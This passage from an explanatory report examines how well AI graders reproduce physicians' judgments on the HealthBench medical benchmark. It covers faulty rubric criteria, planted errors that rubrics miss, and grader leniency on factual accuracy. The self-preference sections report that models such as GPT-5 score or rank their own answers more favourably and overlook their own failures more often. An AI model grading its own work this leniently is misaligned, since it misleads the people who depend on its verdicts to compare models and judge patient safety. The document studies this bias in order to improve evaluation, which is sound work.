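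In the Japanese study and *ClinConsensus*, which both relied largely on criteria written for particular cases, the better AI graders performed about as well as physicians or better. Specific criteria alone evidently do not make AI graders fail. Neither study tested GPT-4.1, but *LiveMedBench* did, and there specific criteria seem to have helped physicians agree with each other more than they helped GPT-4.1 agree with physicians. GPT-4.1 could therefore grade specific criteria more accurately than general ones and still fall further behind physicians.

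Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench's full set of criteria, but they compared graders with the majority verdict of five models. Those five agreed with the majority on 83% to 94% of verdicts, partly because their own verdicts counted toward it. GPT-5, which was not one of the five, agreed on 86%. Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them cannot replace a comparison with physicians.

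The missing test is to have GPT-4.1 and at least two physicians judge a random sample of HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and compare GPT-4.1 with each physician separately. The sample need not be large, since Hisada and colleagues measured their best grader's macro F1 to within about 0.025 with 997 cases. They budgeted 15 minutes per physician for each conversation, or about 40 hours in total, for reviewing the criteria and grading the replies.

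## Faults that agreement with physicians does not reveal

A grader can agree with physicians as often as physicians agree with each other and still produce misleading scores. Its mistakes may favor one company's models, the physicians' criteria may be wrong, or a reply may contain a dangerous error that no criterion mentions.

### Self-preference

Because GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, it may grade answers from OpenAI's models more leniently than other graders would. The meta-evaluation could easily fail to reveal this bias, because macro F1 counts a wrong verdict the same way whichever model it benefits.

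Pombal and colleagues looked for this bias, called self-preference, in 12 models. Each model answered HealthBench's questions and graded all 12 sets of answers. The reference was again a majority vote of five models from different companies, not physicians' verdicts. For each grader and each model it graded, they calculated

bonus = (grader's score − reference score) − (grader's average difference from the reference across all 12 models)

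Subtracting the average removes general strictness. A grader that scores every model five points too low gives each of them a bonus of zero.

On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself 10.9. The Llama models showed no self-preference. Llama 4 Maverick's bonus for itself was −0.2. Llama 4 Scout's was 2.6, but graders from other companies gave Scout an average bonus of 2.5. Four other graders marked themselves down by a statistically clear margin. Across all 12 graders, the average bonus a grader gave itself was 1.4.

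A 4.6-point bonus matters more when the models' scores are close. The reference put GPT-5 first with 71 points and the next model at 63, so the bonus could not have changed which model came first. The five models after GPT-5 were within six points of each other, so a similar bonus could have reordered them.

GPT-5 also overlooked 8.3% of the failures in its own answers, compared with 5.4% of those in unrelated models' answers, a ratio of 1.54. The ratio was still 1.38 when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 only with models of similar quality, so the gap doesn't seem to arise only because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

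None of these results cover GPT-4.1, which was not among the 12 graders. The evidence is mixed on whether graders favor other models from their own company. GPT-5 overlooked failures by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, 1.37 times as often as those of unrelated models, but its bonus for that model was −1.5 points. A direct test would compare GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades, separately for replies from OpenAI's models and replies from other companies' models.

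#### Rankings show a more consistent bias

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every grader they tested. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

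rank bias = (average rank from the seven other graders) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

On average, graders ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other graders ranked them. Every grader compared the same answers, so a model that writes better answers does not appear biased just for ranking them highly. The two OpenAI models had the largest biases, 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest, 0.32. The bias was slightly smaller when graders could see the models' names, so hiding the names does not solve the problem.

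These figures cannot be converted into HealthBench points. When ranking, a grader must choose between answers that may be almost equally good, while on HealthBench it judges whether each answer meets a criterion. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on following instructions, self-preference was much stronger in head-to-head comparisons than in verdicts on single criteria. Ansari and colleagues' graders also scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the results were less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. The planned physician review was also incomplete, so some graders may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

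#### Panels of graders

A common remedy for graders that favor their own answers is to have a panel of models from different companies decide by majority vote. On a panel of five, one such grader changes the verdict only when the other four split evenly.

Pombal and colleagues tested such a panel on programming problems, where software tests establish the right verdict. Grading alone, GPT-5 overlooked failures in its own code 20 times as often as in unrelated models' code. For a five-model panel that included GPT-5, the ratio was still 4.2, partly because the panel's members made the same mistakes. On instruction-following tasks, the panel's improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither team compared a panel with physicians on HealthBench.

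A cheaper safeguard is to add a second grader from another company. Hisada and colleagues planned to do this whenever their main grader and a tested model had the same developer, and to report that model's rank under both graders.

### Faulty criteria

If a criterion is wrong, a grader that applies it correctly still produces a wrong score. The meta-evaluation cannot detect this because it checks whether a reply meets a criterion, not whether the criterion is worth the points assigned to it.

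While adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found several kinds of fault in the original criteria.

| Conversation | Original criterion | Points | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe chest pain and falling blood pressure | Explains what to do while emergency services are arriving | −8 | Penalizes good advice |
| Whether a herbal mix cures migraines | "Incorrectly" states that it cannot definitely cure them | +10 | Calls a correct answer incorrect |
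| Breastfeeding mother taking an antidepressant | Suggests splitting or skipping a dose | +7 | Another criterion deducts 10 points for this advice if the reply does not say to consult the psychiatrist first |
| Leg cramps | Fails to advise immediate care for signs of a blood clot | −10 | Duplicates a +10 criterion for giving that advice |
| Daily squats | "Uses heavily technical terms like." | −7 | Unfinished sentence |

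In the chest pain conversation, the physicians changed the −8 to +8, so a reply with the right advice gains 16 points from the correction. Duplicates are less obviously wrong, but they double the weight of one piece of advice, as in the hemophilia conversation.

Reviewers checked 1,020 criteria and flagged 67 items. About a third of the flagged items, or roughly 2% of the criteria, had faults that came from HealthBench itself. Specialists had already revised the criteria before this review, so the share in the original criteria may be higher. The conversations were not a random sample, so the 2% is not an estimate for HealthBench as a whole.

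#### Criteria that are right in only one country

Some criteria are correct in the country where a physician wrote them but wrong in others. Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies against a direct translation of the original criteria and against a version adapted for Japan. Where a criterion's text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when they graded again with unchanged criteria. Most of the changes adapted criteria to Japan or improved their wording, so the 17.7% does not measure how often HealthBench's criteria are faulty.

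One conversation about acute chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and a criterion worth 9 points required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies in Japanese met that criterion, but 48 met an adapted version that required Japan's number, 119. One reply from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one.

The overall comparison of models changed much less. The average score rose by 0.027, and the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.817, so about 9% of pairs of models swapped order. Faulty or unsuitable criteria can badly distort the score of a single reply while leaving the broad ranking of models mostly intact.

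#### Expert opinion and guidelines

A more general objection is that HealthBench relies on what individual physicians consider good advice. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that it should rely on high-quality clinical evidence instead. They warn that expert opinion can build regional biases and personal habits into the benchmark, to the particular disadvantage of low- and middle-income countries. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark with criteria generated from guidelines, argues that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the medical evidence or clearly justify the points assigned to them.

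A criterion without a citation may still have support. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, examined HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later benchmark of 525 conversations with medical professionals. They found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions were directly supported by a passage in a guideline or similar document. This suggests that physicians mostly do not base their criteria on personal habits. But HealthBench's own criteria, many of them for conversations with the public, may have more or less support. A supporting passage also doesn't show that a criterion has the right number of points.

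Kaul and Khurshid consider the 86% a problem. In large studies, practicing physicians followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, and Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts writing criteria defer to documents instead of using their full experience. They would rather test AI against real patients' outcomes.

One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her physician recognized the swelling as a side effect of one drug, replaced that drug and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence's plan, which it described as guideline-directed, increased the diuretic. A benchmark that rewarded only guideline-based advice could score the worse plan higher.

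Guidelines also differ between countries. Hisada and colleagues' specialists flagged guidelines as needing adaptation in 19 of the 79 conversations. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* addresses this by linking each medical criterion to a specific passage and recording details such as the document's version, region and patient population. Users can then check whether the source is current and applies to their patients, but not whether following it would produce the best outcome.

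### Errors that no criterion mentions

Physicians write each rubric before seeing the reply, so they cannot anticipate every error a model might make. A reply can meet every positive criterion and still recommend a hundred times the correct dose.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often such errors affect the score. They took 500 HealthBench questions and had OpenAI's o3 answer them. Another model then planted a single error in a copy of the answer and left the rest unchanged. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. The researchers graded both versions against the same HealthBench rubric and calculated

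AUROC = (share of pairs in which the original scores higher) + ½ · (share of ties)

HealthBench reached 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. The share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share in which the altered version did. Ties were the most common result, so the original scored higher in at most 40% of pairs. In at least 60%, the planted error did not lower the answer's score.

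Many of these errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 pairs, two to a pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although clinicians strongly agreed that they mattered.

A better grader would not solve the problem. Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues graded 2,039 pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. The criteria made more difference. Question-specific criteria had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for generic criteria shared across questions. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, was close to chance.

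The planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, and the original answers may have contained errors too. HealthBench is mainly meant to compare models, not to certify single answers, and its ranking could still be right if models that make more unexpected errors also fail more of the listed criteria. Farrow and colleagues did not test this, but their results do show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

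#### A general check for factual errors

One solution is a criterion that covers any factual error, and some HealthBench rubrics already have one. Kaul and Khurshid published GPT-4.1's verdicts on 5,105 meta-evaluation cases in which the grader had to decide whether an answer was factually accurate. Two physicians had also judged each case.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both physicians say accurate | Physicians split | Both physicians say inaccurate |
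|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

From these counts, GPT-4.1 has a macro F1 of 0.62 against individual physicians, and the physicians have 0.63 against each other. By OpenAI's standard, the grader performs about as well as a physician. But GPT-4.1 is more lenient, calling 88% of answers accurate, compared with the physicians' 79%. Both physicians found an error in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 called 246 (55%) of those accurate. When one physician called an answer inaccurate, the other agreed 42% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 29%. This leniency doesn't show in macro F1 because when a physician calls an answer accurate, GPT-4.1 agrees more often than the other physician does.

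The physicians may also be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the data contain no independent answer key. Even if GPT-4.1 is right whenever both physicians agree with it, its accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%.

#### Targeted criteria and web searches

Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error they had planted. The grader then caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments. But these criteria specified which errors to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

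They also had a model split each answer into separate claims and check them with web searches. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, this method caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Experts would need to check those claims to tell which were false alarms and which were real errors that HealthBench had missed.
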